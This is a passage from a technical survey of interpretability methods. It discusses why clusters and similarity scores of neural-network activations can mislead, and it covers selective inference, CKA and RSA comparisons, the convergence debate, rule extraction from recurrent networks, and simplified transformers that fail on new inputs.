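Holding out half of the data does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose a researcher finds the cut on the first 100 numbers and then uses it to split 100 new ones. The two new groups also differ by about 1.6 standard deviations, because the cut sorts the numbers by their own values. Held-out data works if the test measures something the grouping did not use. For example, a researcher could assign new prompts to existing clusters by their activations and then compare the prompts' labels across clusters.

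Selective inference corrects the p-value instead. Gao and colleagues ask how often a difference this large would occur if the clusters had the same true average, counting only datasets that would lead the algorithm to the same clusters:

$p = P\big(\|\bar X_1-\bar X_2\| \ge \|\bar x_1-\bar x_2\| \;\big|\; \text{same clusters}\big)$

Here $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_2$ are the observed cluster averages, and $\bar X_1$ and $\bar X_2$ are the averages in a hypothetical new dataset. To make this computable, the method also holds fixed everything except the distance between the two clusters. It moves the clusters together or apart and records which distances leave the clustering unchanged. In one example the observed distance was 4, and the algorithm found the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. The test therefore compares 4 only with distances of 2.8 or more. On the 600 blood cells, the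 corrected p-values were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. On a mixture of three real cell types, all three p-values were below $10^{-27}$.

Chen and Witten extended the method to k-means, and *Statistical Testing Framework for Clustering Pipelines by Selective Inference* (2026) extends it to analyses with several steps. But the correction can miss real differences. In Gao and colleagues' penguin data, three pairs of clusters from different species had p-values between 0.07 and 0.71. The method also assumes normally distributed data, which poorly describes activations with massive outliers. A small p-value shows only that two clusters have different averages, and the two ends of a smooth continuum also have different averages.

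*Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2023) splits each observation in two instead of splitting the sample. If a number $x$ has normal noise with known variance $\sigma^2$, one can draw $z$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2/4$. The values $x/2+z$ and $x/2-z$ are then independent, so one can use the first to form the clusters and the second to test them. Every point appears in both parts, so there are no new points to assign to clusters. Choosing $\sigma^2$ is difficult for activations because the same input normally gives the same vector each time, so there is no measurement noise to estimate.

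A simulated comparison may be more practical. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes ClusterDE, a method from cell biology that generates artificial data with only one cluster and runs the full analysis on it. The results show how large a difference clustering alone can produce.

### When several explanations fit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that better statistics will not be enough, because the data often don't single out one explanation. An explanation is identifiable if it fits the evidence better than every permitted alternative. If several fit equally well, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

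Its worked example is a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting B to 0 leaves every output unchanged, so "the network uses only A" is a faithful description, meaning it gives the same outputs as the full network. "The network uses only B" is equally faithful and equally simple, so preferring simpler explanations doesn't help choose between them. Changing the units directly shows that both descriptions are wrong. If A is set to 1 while the input is 0, the full network outputs 1, but the B-only description predicts 0. The same test on B rules out the A-only description, so the correct description must include both units.

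Some researchers hold that a network implements one particular algorithm and that the task is to find it. According to the study, they too need evidence that rules out the alternatives. Under its standard, exploratory work does not need such evidence, because its purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

Clusters raise the same problem. When harm and prompt length coincide in a sample, the activations fit equally well whether the model groups prompts by harm or by length. Comparing the model with a thousand random networks would not show which explanation is correct.

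## Comparing models and architectures

Separately fitted plots of two networks are weak evidence of whether the networks group their inputs in the same way, though researchers often compare them for this purpose. PCA finds new directions for each network and can flip either axis, and t-SNE and UMAP layouts can differ even between runs on one network. The coordinates behind the plots don't correspond either. Reordering the neurons in a layer, together with their connections, changes the activation vectors but not the outputs, so the 17th number in one network's vectors may have nothing to do with the 17th in another's. Two layers can also have different widths, which makes it impossible to subtract one's vectors from the other's.

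A researcher can run the same prompts through two networks and check whether prompts that lie close together in one network's representations also lie close together in the other's.

### Four prompts in three models

In this invented example, three models each turn a request into two numbers. The requests are harmful or harmless, and in English or French.

| Request | Model A | Model B | Model C |
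|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, English | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Harmful, French | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | (1, −2) |
| Harmless, English | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | (−1, 2) |
| Harmless, French | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | (−1, −2) |

Models A and B both place harmful requests far from harmless ones and keep the two languages close together. Their plots look different only because B is A turned by 90 degrees, so A is wide and B is tall. Model C places the two languages far apart and keeps harmful and harmless requests close together. Without labels, though, its plot is identical to B's, because both models use the same four positions.

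Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe a method from neuroscience that detects this. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) records the distances between a system's responses to a set of inputs, then compares those distances across systems. Four prompts give six distances, two of each kind:

| Pair of requests | A and B | C |
|---|---|---|
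| Differ only in language | 2 | 4 |
| Differ only in harm | 4 | 2 |
| Differ in both | 4.47 | 4.47 |

The rank correlation of the six distances is 1 for A and B and 0.50 for A and C. The ordinary correlation for A and C is −0.16, so a report should state the type of correlation used.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) works directly from the activations. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activation vectors, with one row per input and each column centred. Then

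$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \dfrac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced this measure for comparing networks. They show that the numerator also equals the sum of products of matching entries in $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, the two tables of similarities between inputs, so CKA compares arrangements too. For models A and C, $X^\top X$ has 16 and 4 on its diagonal, $Y^\top Y$ has 4 and 16, $Y^\top X$ has 8 and 8, and all other entries are zero. The score is 128/272, or 0.47.

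Procrustes alignment rotates, reflects and rescales one set of points to fit another as closely as possible, then measures the remaining mismatch. It fits B to A exactly, but its best fit of C to A accounts for 64% of the squared spread.

Researchers can also compare nearest neighbours, or cluster each model's activations separately and compute the adjusted Rand index between the two sets of clusters. The last column below gives the average score for A and C when one model's prompts are paired at random with the other's.

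| Measure | A and B | A and C | A and C, random pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, rank correlation | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| CKA | 1 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Fit after rotation and rescaling | 1 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Shared nearest neighbour | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Adjusted Rand index, two clusters | 1 | −0.50 | 0 |

Random pairing gives a slightly higher CKA than the observed 0.47, so this score is not evidence of even moderate similarity. Four prompts are far too few for a real study, but high CKA from random pairing is a problem in larger studies too.

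### Choosing a measure

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should be unaffected by rotation and uniform scaling, but not by every invertible linear change. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, is unaffected by all of them. It gives A and C a perfect score, because halving the first coordinate of A and doubling the second produces C. This is defensible because the next layer could undo the change by adjusting its weights. But when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, any such measure gives essentially the same score to every network, so a comparison using 1,000 prompts and vectors of 4,096 numbers would be worthless. Kornblith and colleagues also point out that networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar large principal components, and CCA discards information about the components' size.

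In their tests, CKA matched corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starts, which earlier measures failed to do. They also found that wider networks learn more similar representations, and that networks trained on different datasets resemble each other in early layers but not in later ones. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on three tasks. The networks' representations grouped by architecture under both CKA and SVCCA, a form of CCA that first drops directions with little variance. Because the two measures ignore different things, their agreement is better evidence than a high score on either one.

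Nobody knows the true similarity of two networks, so benchmarks check whether a measure tracks something observable. *ReSi* (2024) applied six tests to 24 measures, using networks for images, language and graphs. According to *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which tests a new measure on the benchmark, *ReSi* covers 14 architectures, each trained from ten random starts on seven datasets. Some of the tests take the 45 pairs among ten networks and check whether the pairs a measure scores as more similar also differ less in accuracy or outputs. *From Layers to Networks* calls the performance of similarity measures "very task-dependent". *ReSi* does not compare models that take different kinds of input, such as images and text, and does not vary the preprocessing. Preprocessing matters for language models because a coordinate that dominates Euclidean distances can also dominate RSA and CKA.

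### Recovering subclasses that nobody labelled

Comparing clusters shows which inputs two networks group differently, while a similarity score gives only a number. Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, trained image classifiers on 13 broad categories such as "garment" and "bird". Each category contained four narrower classes, whose labels the networks never received. Nguyen and Kornblith then clustered the activation vectors within each broad category and measured how well the clusters matched the narrower classes, using purity and adjusted mutual information, which corrects for chance.

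With the natural categories, the match between the clusters and the hidden classes was above chance but low. Nguyen and Kornblith then assigned the 52 narrower classes to the 13 categories at random and trained new networks. The clusters in these networks matched the hidden classes much better, especially in late layers. They suggest that a network can recognise birds by features that all birds share, but when a category mixes unrelated objects, the network may have to learn each kind separately. The images were the same in both cases, so the training labels affected which groups formed, even though neither set of labels named the groups.

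Architecture affected where the best clusters appeared. In ResNet-50, a common image network, they appeared in the last layer, while in the older VGG-16 they appeared in the first of the three final layers. Comparing only the last layers would therefore have put VGG-16 at a disadvantage. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, moved VGG-16's best layer earlier without improving its best score.

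ViT-B, an image network with the same basic design as a language model, had a lower best score than ResNet-50. It was also less accurate, classifying 81.3% of images correctly with the natural categories and 72.6% with the shuffled ones, compared with 92.2% and 88.3% for ResNet-50. These figures, from Nguyen and Kornblith, don't support their description of the two kinds of network as performing similarly. The difference in accuracy may partly explain the difference in clusters. Separating the effect of accuracy from that of design would require networks of different designs with equal accuracy.

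Nguyen and Kornblith also trained the same architecture from three random starts. The three networks matched the hidden classes about equally well at each layer, but the adjusted Rand index between their clusters was low except in the last few layers of networks trained on the shuffled categories. Two training runs can score alike while grouping the images differently, so a description of the clusters in one network may not apply to a retrained copy.

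### Examples in the prompt and fine-tuning

A language model can improve at a task through in-context learning, which puts a few solved examples in the prompt, or through fine-tuning, which changes the weights. Doimo, Serra and colleagues compared the two in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2024), using 9,181 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They recorded the last token's activation vector at every layer of several open models and clustered the vectors with a density-based method that determines the number of clusters from the data. They then compared the clusters with the questions' subjects and with their correct answers (A to D).

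The table gives the highest adjusted Rand index (ARI) with the subjects, which occurred in early layers, and the typical ARI with the answers in later layers.

| Model | Subjects, five examples in prompt | Answers, five examples in prompt | Answers, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.82 | below 0.05 | about 0.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.63 | below 0.05 | about 0.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.72 | 0.35 to 0.40 | about 0.45 |

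Without examples in the prompt, the ARI between clusters and subjects stayed below 0.27. With five examples, 75 of the 77 clusters in layer 4 of Llama 3 8B had more than 80% of their points from one subject. Related subjects were also near each other, with medicine next to biology and physics next to chemistry. Fine-tuning changed the later layers most, producing a few large clusters there that mostly corresponded to answer letters.

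Doimo and colleagues fine-tuned the models to about the same accuracy as they reached with five examples in the prompt. In the smaller models, the two methods gave very different groupings despite the similar accuracy. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the groupings were more similar in the later layers. A plot of a base model's activations is therefore a poor guide to the clusters in its fine-tuned version, even if both give mostly the same answers.

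Shared text, rather than learning, may explain why the prompts clustered by subject. The examples came from a set with only five questions per subject. If each prompt used examples from its own subject, as is usual with this benchmark, all the five-example prompts on a subject contained the same five questions, and early layers could have grouped them by this text. Clustering the prompts by word counts alone would show how much of the 0.82 can be reproduced without a language model.

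### The dispute over convergence

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. It holds that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. The main evidence came from 1,024 images with captions. For each pair, Huh and colleagues found the ten nearest images in a vision model and the ten nearest captions in a language model, then counted how many of those images and captions belonged together. Better language models had more neighbours in common with vision models.

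Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to convergence. Wide layers raise the CKA of unrelated data. If $r_X$ and $r_Y$ are the effective numbers of directions in two representations and $n$ is the number of inputs, random pairing gives an average CKA of

$\dfrac{\sqrt{r_X r_Y}}{n-1}, \qquad r = \dfrac{(\sum_k \lambda_k)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$

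where the $\lambda_k$ are the variances along the principal components. In the four-prompt example, $r$ is 1.47 for both models, and 1.47/3 is the 0.49 in the table. Two unrelated sets of 1,024 random vectors, each with 4,096 independent numbers of equal variance, would score about 0.80. Real activations vary along fewer directions, so their baseline is lower. Reporting the best match among all pairs of layers, as researchers usually do, inflates the scores of deep models further.

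Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the pairing between inputs many times and repeating the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best layers. If $\tau$ is the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores and $s$ is the observed score, the corrected score is $\max(0, (s-\tau)/(1-\tau))$. For example, an observed score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 when $\tau$ is 0.5. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

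In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also question the evidence from neighbours. In a collection of 1,024 items, two models may agree on a neighbour only because nothing closer is available. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, the share of matching neighbours fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. With more items to choose from, a vision model may find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbours in the larger collections, so size alone doesn't eliminate agreement. Matches between images and text also stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

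They found that longer captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words. With such captions, agreement between vision and language models reached 83% to 92% of the agreement between vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51% to 58% by RSA. CKA depends mostly on a few directions with high variance, while their version of RSA ranks all the distances. Depending on which measure they used, researchers could therefore describe the same models as nearly aligned or far apart. The tendency for more capable language models to agree more with vision models also weakened among newer models. Among 55 language models, the line fitted to the original ones predicted the newer ones' agreement with vision worse than a simple average did, when reasoning or knowledge benchmarks measured ability.

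Shi, Han and colleagues argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that these studies disagree partly because they apply tests of different strength. Two models can rank all distances identically, and so share every neighbour, yet have low CKA because one stretches large distances more than the other. They also criticise the correction for the best pair of layers, because its threshold tends to follow the layers with the most effective directions, which need not be the layers where the models match. In one family of language models, the correction changed CKA's trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they chose a middle or final layer in advance, the trend kept its sign. They regard global convergence as an open question.

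They also reply to Koepke and colleagues that comparing ten nearest neighbours among 15 million tests much finer distinctions than comparing ten among 1,024, so some of the fall is due to scale. Koepke and colleagues accept the point about scale but hold that full convergence would also require agreement on fine distinctions. By that standard, vision and language models have not converged. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise warns that a rise in one similarity score does not imply convergence in every respect.

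Shuffling the inputs doesn't rule out similarity that comes from the architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports higher similarity scores for untrained language models than for trained ones. It attributes this to shared design features, such as the rule that each token can draw only on earlier ones, and concludes that training makes the models less similar. A claim that several language models learned the same structure, such as similar persona components, therefore also needs a comparison with untrained models.

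### Important features with little variance

CKA and RSA, like PCA, give more weight to features that cause more variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that variance can be a poor guide to what a network computes. Its main example is a small network from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024), trained on lists of 32 zeros and ones to give two separate yes-or-no answers. The easy answer was the value of one input, and the hard answer was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which none of those four reveals on its own. The network learned to give both answers perfectly, including on new lists.

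They then examined the last layer before the output, where each feature determines one answer. To measure a feature's share of the variance, they predicted each neuron's activation from the feature's value alone and calculated how much of the total variance these predictions explained. The easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one about 5%. This tenfold difference means that the easy feature's two groups lie about three times as far apart as the hard feature's. The network can still use the hard feature because the final weights can amplify a small difference.

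A PCA plot of this layer shows two clean clusters, separated entirely by the easy feature, with the hard feature's values mixed within each. A researcher would conclude from the plot that the network computes only the easy feature, missing half of what it does. Looking at individual neurons doesn't solve the problem, because even those that carry information about the hard feature tend to respond more to the easy one.

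Similarity scores can mislead in the same way. In RSA, networks trained on both tasks looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy task and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard task did not look much like each other. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on several easy tasks, which could not do the hard ones. Ranking models by representational similarity would therefore have paired networks that compute different things.

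The experiments point to two main causes:

- **Learning order.** Networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned first take up more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.
- **Several ways to compute the hard feature.** A network can work out whether exactly one of two inputs is on by combining "at least one" with "not both", or by combining "only the first" with "only the second". These methods leave different patterns of activation, which spreads the variance over more directions and makes networks with the same task look less alike.

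The gap disappeared when the researchers trained on the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs. They found similar biases in language and image networks. A feature's frequency in the training data and its position in the output also affected its share of the variance. Some combinations of architecture, task and training method reversed the bias.

This suggests that models may also appear to converge because the easiest features dominate all of them, whether or not those features matter most. Koepke and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since agreement between vision and language models peaked at 0.75 with only the three largest directions and fell to 0.55 with all directions. But Lampinen and colleagues also consider a more favourable explanation, that learning and efficient computation limit the range of workable representations.

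Lampinen and colleagues' most extreme case is homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces an encrypted result that is unreadable without the key but decrypts to what the ordinary computation would have given at that step. The example proves that a system can compute with information that no simple analysis of its activations would find. It doesn't show that trained networks work this way, and they note that such computation is too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason learned representations are simpler.

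They still defend analysing representations. The easy feature in their network is real and affects the output, and networks that share it look similar because they share part of their computation. A feature with a large share of the variance can also influence what a network learns next. They object to treating the features that such methods find as a complete list. A cluster in a PCA plot can therefore be good evidence that a network represents a feature, but its absence is weak evidence against this.

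A new similarity measure is unlikely to solve this. Cosine similarity showed similar biases, and giving every direction equal weight would amplify noise, since most directions in the small network have no effect on its two answers. Experiments that change activations help, but researchers usually choose which features to change from PCA, regression or clustering, so they may never test the hard feature. A strong change to one feature can also hide the contribution of others. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the system's behaviour as fully as possible and then checking which parts the known features explain. In their network, changing the easy feature would leave the second answer unexplained, so researchers would know to keep looking.

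## Testing whether clusters predict what a model does

Researchers can most easily compare clusters with behaviour in agents trained by reinforcement learning, which teaches a network by trial and error using a reward such as points in a game. Each activation vector comes with a visible action, so researchers can cluster the activations from many games and look at what the agent was doing at the moments in each cluster.

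### Behaviour clusters in reinforcement learning agents

Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning*, trained agents to find a hidden goal in a simulated maze where a pink wall blocked a shortcut in some runs. They recorded the 64 numbers in each agent's memory layer at every step of 100 test runs, projected them into two dimensions with UMAP, and grouped the projected points into four clusters with k-means. In well-trained agents, the clusters often matched stretches of the route. Steps inside the final corridor rarely shared a cluster with steps before it, and the shortcut and the longer route often fell in different clusters.

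UMAP itself can produce the clusters seen in a plot, but Liu and Borisyuk also measured distances in the full activation space. They compared activations on the way to the shortcut with activations on the way to the long route's entrance, and the distance between them grew during training. Agents see the pink wall only when the shortcut is closed, so better agents might have had views that differed more between the two routes. To rule this out, Liu and Borisyuk fed every agent the same recorded moves, and the distance still grew with training. They concluded that the agents encode their intended route as well as their position.

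The replay rules out changes in what the agents saw. But an agent's choices had no effect during the replay, so its activations can't have been a plan that produced those routes. They may reflect the agent's heading and recent view, which differ between the two routes. Switching off some nodes would show whether the agent then takes a different route, but Liu and Borisyuk leave that to future work.

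*CODEX* (Mathes, Inman and colleagues, 2023) clustered the internal states of agents in two games, using UMAP and then HDBSCAN. In MiniGrid, a small grid game, the agent has to fetch a key and open a door. One typical 24-step run gave three clusters, divided at about the points where the agent picked up the key and opened the door. In StarCraft II, a much more complex strategy game, HDBSCAN marked every point as noise in every run. Mathes and colleagues suggest that the MiniGrid states clustered because the agent had trained for longer in a simpler environment.

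The StarCraft result doesn't show that the agent lacked distinct internal states, because its states may vary too much within a run for a density-based method to find clusters. The MiniGrid result is also weaker evidence than it seems. Consecutive steps usually have similar activations, so three clusters along a path must meet somewhere, and taking a key or opening a door changes the image the agent receives.

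Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, point out that earlier t-SNE studies of Atari games had a similar problem. The scenes were fixed, so nobody could tell whether the agents grouped situations by meaning or by similar pixels. Zhang et al. used games with varied scenes, and a t-SNE plot of a standard agent showed no clear clusters. They then trained an agent together with an added clustering module, which produced clear clusters that human reviewers mostly found easy to interpret. But the module's training objective encouraged the activations to bunch together, so the result isn't evidence that ordinary agents form such clusters.

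Clusters can still help researchers find mistakes. *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering* (Remman and Lekkas, 2024) studies an agent that drives an underpowered car up a hill. Remman and Lekkas found 17 clusters in the full space and 42 after a projection to 13 dimensions. Neither number is a reliable count of the agent's behaviours, because they chose the projection's main setting for its clear visual separation and forced noise points into clusters. But the clusters led them to two starting positions where the agent seemed to behave inconsistently. Forcing a different first move from one position raised the total reward from 17 to 22, and forcing the first three moves from the other raised it from 37 to 41. These gains show that the agent's moves were poor, but not that the clusters caused them, because Remman and Lekkas changed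 the moves and not the activations.

When a cluster matches a behaviour in recorded runs, the activations carried information about that behaviour in those runs. The match doesn't show that the activations caused the behaviour, because an agent's actions change what it sees next. A cluster that matches left turns may contain activations that make the agent turn left, or activations produced by what it sees after turning. The cluster may also match the agent's position, heading or time since the start just as well as it matches the turns.

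### Replacing activations with their clusters

A stronger test simplifies the activations while the network runs and checks whether the output stays the same:

1. Cluster the activation vectors from a sample of inputs and save the cluster centres. For a projection, save the first few principal components instead.
2. Run the network on a test input up to the chosen layer.
3. Replace the activation vector $h$ with a simplified version $\tilde h$, which is either the nearest cluster centre or the projection of $h$ onto the saved components.
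4. Let the remaining layers, $f$, compute the output from $\tilde h$.
5. Repeat for $n$ inputs and count how often the output is unchanged:

$\text{agreement} = \dfrac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(\tilde h_i) = f(h_i)\}$

High agreement means the simplified description is faithful on those inputs. Kitouni and colleagues ran this kind of test on a network for nuclear physics, keeping only its first few components.

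A clustering or projection can fit the activations well and still fail to predict the network's answers. Suppose four activation vectors are (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), and the network answers "yes" only when the second number is positive. K-means with two clusters splits the points by the first number, with a silhouette score of 0.90, and the first principal component holds 99% of the variance. But replacing each point with its cluster centre or its projection onto that component sets the second number to 0, so the network always answers "no" and matches its original answers only 50% of the time.

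Agreement can also be high for reasons unrelated to the clusters. If a model gives the same answer to 95% of inputs, a description that always predicts that answer scores 95%. And if later layers don't use the chosen layer's activations at that token, replacing them won't change the output. Researchers can check for both problems by replacing every activation vector with the overall average. If agreement stays high, the test provides no evidence about the clusters.

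### Extracting rules from recurrent networks

The replacement test developed from work on recurrent networks, which update a memory vector, called the hidden state, after each symbol they read. Researchers have tried to turn such networks into finite-state machines since the early 1990s, according to *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020). A finite-state machine has a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the symbol read. For example, a machine that checks whether a string contains an even number of 1s needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". Each 1 switches the state and each 0 leaves it unchanged.

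*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) describes the usual method for extracting a finite state machine from a network. Researchers collect the network's hidden states as it reads many strings, cluster them, treat each cluster as one state of the machine, and record which cluster follows which after each symbol. The method relies on the "clustering hypothesis" that a well-trained network's hidden states form groups that match the states of the correct machine. This assumption often fails visibly, with the same symbol leading from one cluster to two different ones.

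Evidence for the hypothesis was sometimes weak. *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN* (2018), for example, supported it with t-SNE plots of hidden states. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues tested it directly in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023). They trained recurrent networks on 59 tasks whose correct state machine was known, and kept the 1,350 networks that were at least 80% accurate. They then checked whether the hidden states in each cluster all corresponded to a single state of the machine.

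K-means with eight times as many clusters as the machine had states passed this test perfectly in 58% of the networks, but in the worst case its clusters were badly mixed. A classifier given the correct states could separate them perfectly in 91% of the networks, so the information was usually present even when k-means did not separate the states. Mean shift, another clustering method, did even better at its finest setting, but it sometimes made about 1,500 clusters from 2,500 points. Clusters that small are almost certain to be pure, but they do very little to simplify the data.

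Muškardin and colleagues conclude that clusters mostly match the machine's states, but warn against relying on this alone in safety-critical uses such as autonomous driving. Clusters became purer as the networks became more accurate during training. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) similarly reports that extraction worked better when training continued after a network had learned its task perfectly, because the extra training compressed its hidden states.

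### Replacing the memory of game-playing agents

An extracted machine is normally a separate program that imitates the network. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, put the simplified states back into the network and let it play. They trained a small extra network to convert each memory vector into a code of −1s, 0s and 1s and then reconstruct the vector from the code. They did the same for the agent's observations of the screen. All moments with the same code have the same reconstructed memory, so each code acts as a cluster.

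| Game | Original score | Right after replacement | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | Not needed |
| Breakout | 773 | 25 to 85 | 377 to 423 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365 to 520 | 1,040 to 1,430 |

The middle column is the best guide to faithfulness, because further training changes the network the codes are meant to describe. By that measure, the description worked in Pong and Bowling but failed badly in the other two games. Part of the loss in Breakout came after the first board was cleared, when the player has to press a button to continue. The simplified agent never pressed it, even after further training. Such moments are a tiny share of the data, so a reconstruction can be accurate on average and still miss them.

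Where the replacement worked, Koul and colleagues learned something about the agents that watching the games had not shown. They reduced the Pong agent to an equivalent machine with three states and ten kinds of observation, in which each observation alone determined the action, so the agent didn't need its memory. The Bowling agent ignored the screen and played a fixed sequence of moves.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found these reduced machines hard to interpret because a single state could cover frames that a person would consider unrelated. They worked with the larger machines instead, looking for decision points, where the next state depends on what is on the screen. One machine for Pong had only one decision point that looked meaningful, where the agent chose between different loops of moves. The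 choice depended on a tiny difference in the ball's position between odd and even rounds. When they removed all but one option, the score stayed at 21.

In all seven Atari games they studied, Danesh and colleagues could also remove every decision point without lowering the score, which left a fixed sequence of moves. An agent's behaviour can therefore depend on a cluster even when the choice made there doesn't affect its success. Equal scores also don't prove that a pruned machine is faithful to the original, since the two sometimes made different moves. The fixed sequences worked only because these versions of the games had no randomness. In versions with randomness, different playthroughs produced mostly different states, and the machines were much harder to analyse.

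### Simplified transformers on nested brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) applied the replacement test to transformers, the design behind today's language models. They asked whether a simplified description that is faithful on familiar inputs stays faithful on new ones. They trained small two-layer transformers on 200,000 sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. After "( [ ] {", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is "}".

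The model finds it with an attention head. The head computes a query vector and a key vector for each token, then multiplies the current token's query by the keys of that token and all earlier ones:

$\text{weight}_{ij} = \dfrac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j}}{\sum_{l\le i} e^{q_i\cdot k_l}}$

Token $i$ takes most of its information from the tokens with the largest weights. Plots of the keys and queries suggested that the first layer computes how deeply each bracket is nested, and the second layer attends to the latest bracket at the matching depth. When Friedman and colleagues sorted the queries into 16 clusters, most clusters corresponded to a particular depth, and the nearest cluster of keys usually had the same depth.

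They tested three simplifications of the second layer's attention head:

- **Fewer dimensions.** They projected the keys and queries, which have 32 numbers each, onto the main directions found by singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA.
- **Clusters.** They replaced each key and query with its nearest k-means centre.
- **One-hot attention.** They gave all the weight to the highest-scoring token and none to the others.

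The directions and cluster centres were fitted to 1,000 training sequences, but one-hot attention needs no data. Each test set contained 20,000 new sequences, and the score covered only closing brackets at least 10 positions after their matching opening brackets.

| Test set | What is new | Original model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | Only the types of bracket | 100% |
| Unseen structures | The order of opening and closing | Nearly 100% |
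| Unseen depth | Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% |

Four dimensions were enough to preserve nearly 100% of the model's predictions on seen structures. On unseen structures, the simplified model often gave different answers, although the original was still almost always right. Replacing keys and queries with cluster centres had the same problem. Both simplifications therefore made the model look worse at handling new inputs than it was. A researcher who tested only on seen structures would miss this and conclude that the four dimensions explain the attention head.

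One-hot attention, by contrast, made the model slightly more accurate than the original on deeper nesting, though it was faithful to the original on both seen and unseen structures. The original often gave the correct bracket the largest weight but spread too much weight over other tokens. One-hot attention removed this error by putting all the weight on one token. Someone who studied only the simplified version would therefore overestimate how well the original handles deep nesting, which is more dangerous in a safety assessment than underestimating it.

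### Code completion

Friedman and colleagues then trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions. They simplified one attention head at a time and tested the models on new Java functions, Java functions with deeper nesting, and code in three other languages. They counted only characters that the original model predicted correctly. The simplified models matched the original less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, and the difference was statistically significant.

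Deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in code written by people, other nearby text also helps predict the next bracket, so a damaged attention head matters less. The gap was larger for predictions that require an exact rule, such as closing a bracket or repeating a name used earlier in the function. One head appeared to handle this copying. When they reduced its keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16, the model kept 75% of its correct predictions for repeated words in Java, and as few as 61% in a new language.

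A third task was to turn written instructions into commands. The simplified models were just as faithful on instructions that used a familiar verb in new combinations, but slightly less faithful on sequences longer than those in training. A new kind of input therefore doesn't always cause a failure, and only testing can show whether it does.

### Why a description fails on new inputs

A fitted description depends on the inputs used to fit it as well as on the network. If the activations in a sample don't vary along some direction, PCA drops that direction, even if the network uses it for other inputs. Similarly, if no bracket in the sample is deeper than 10, no cluster centre represents a depth of 13. When activations are replaced with cluster centres, a bracket at depth 13 gets the centre of a shallower one, and the attention head then searches for its partner at the wrong depth.

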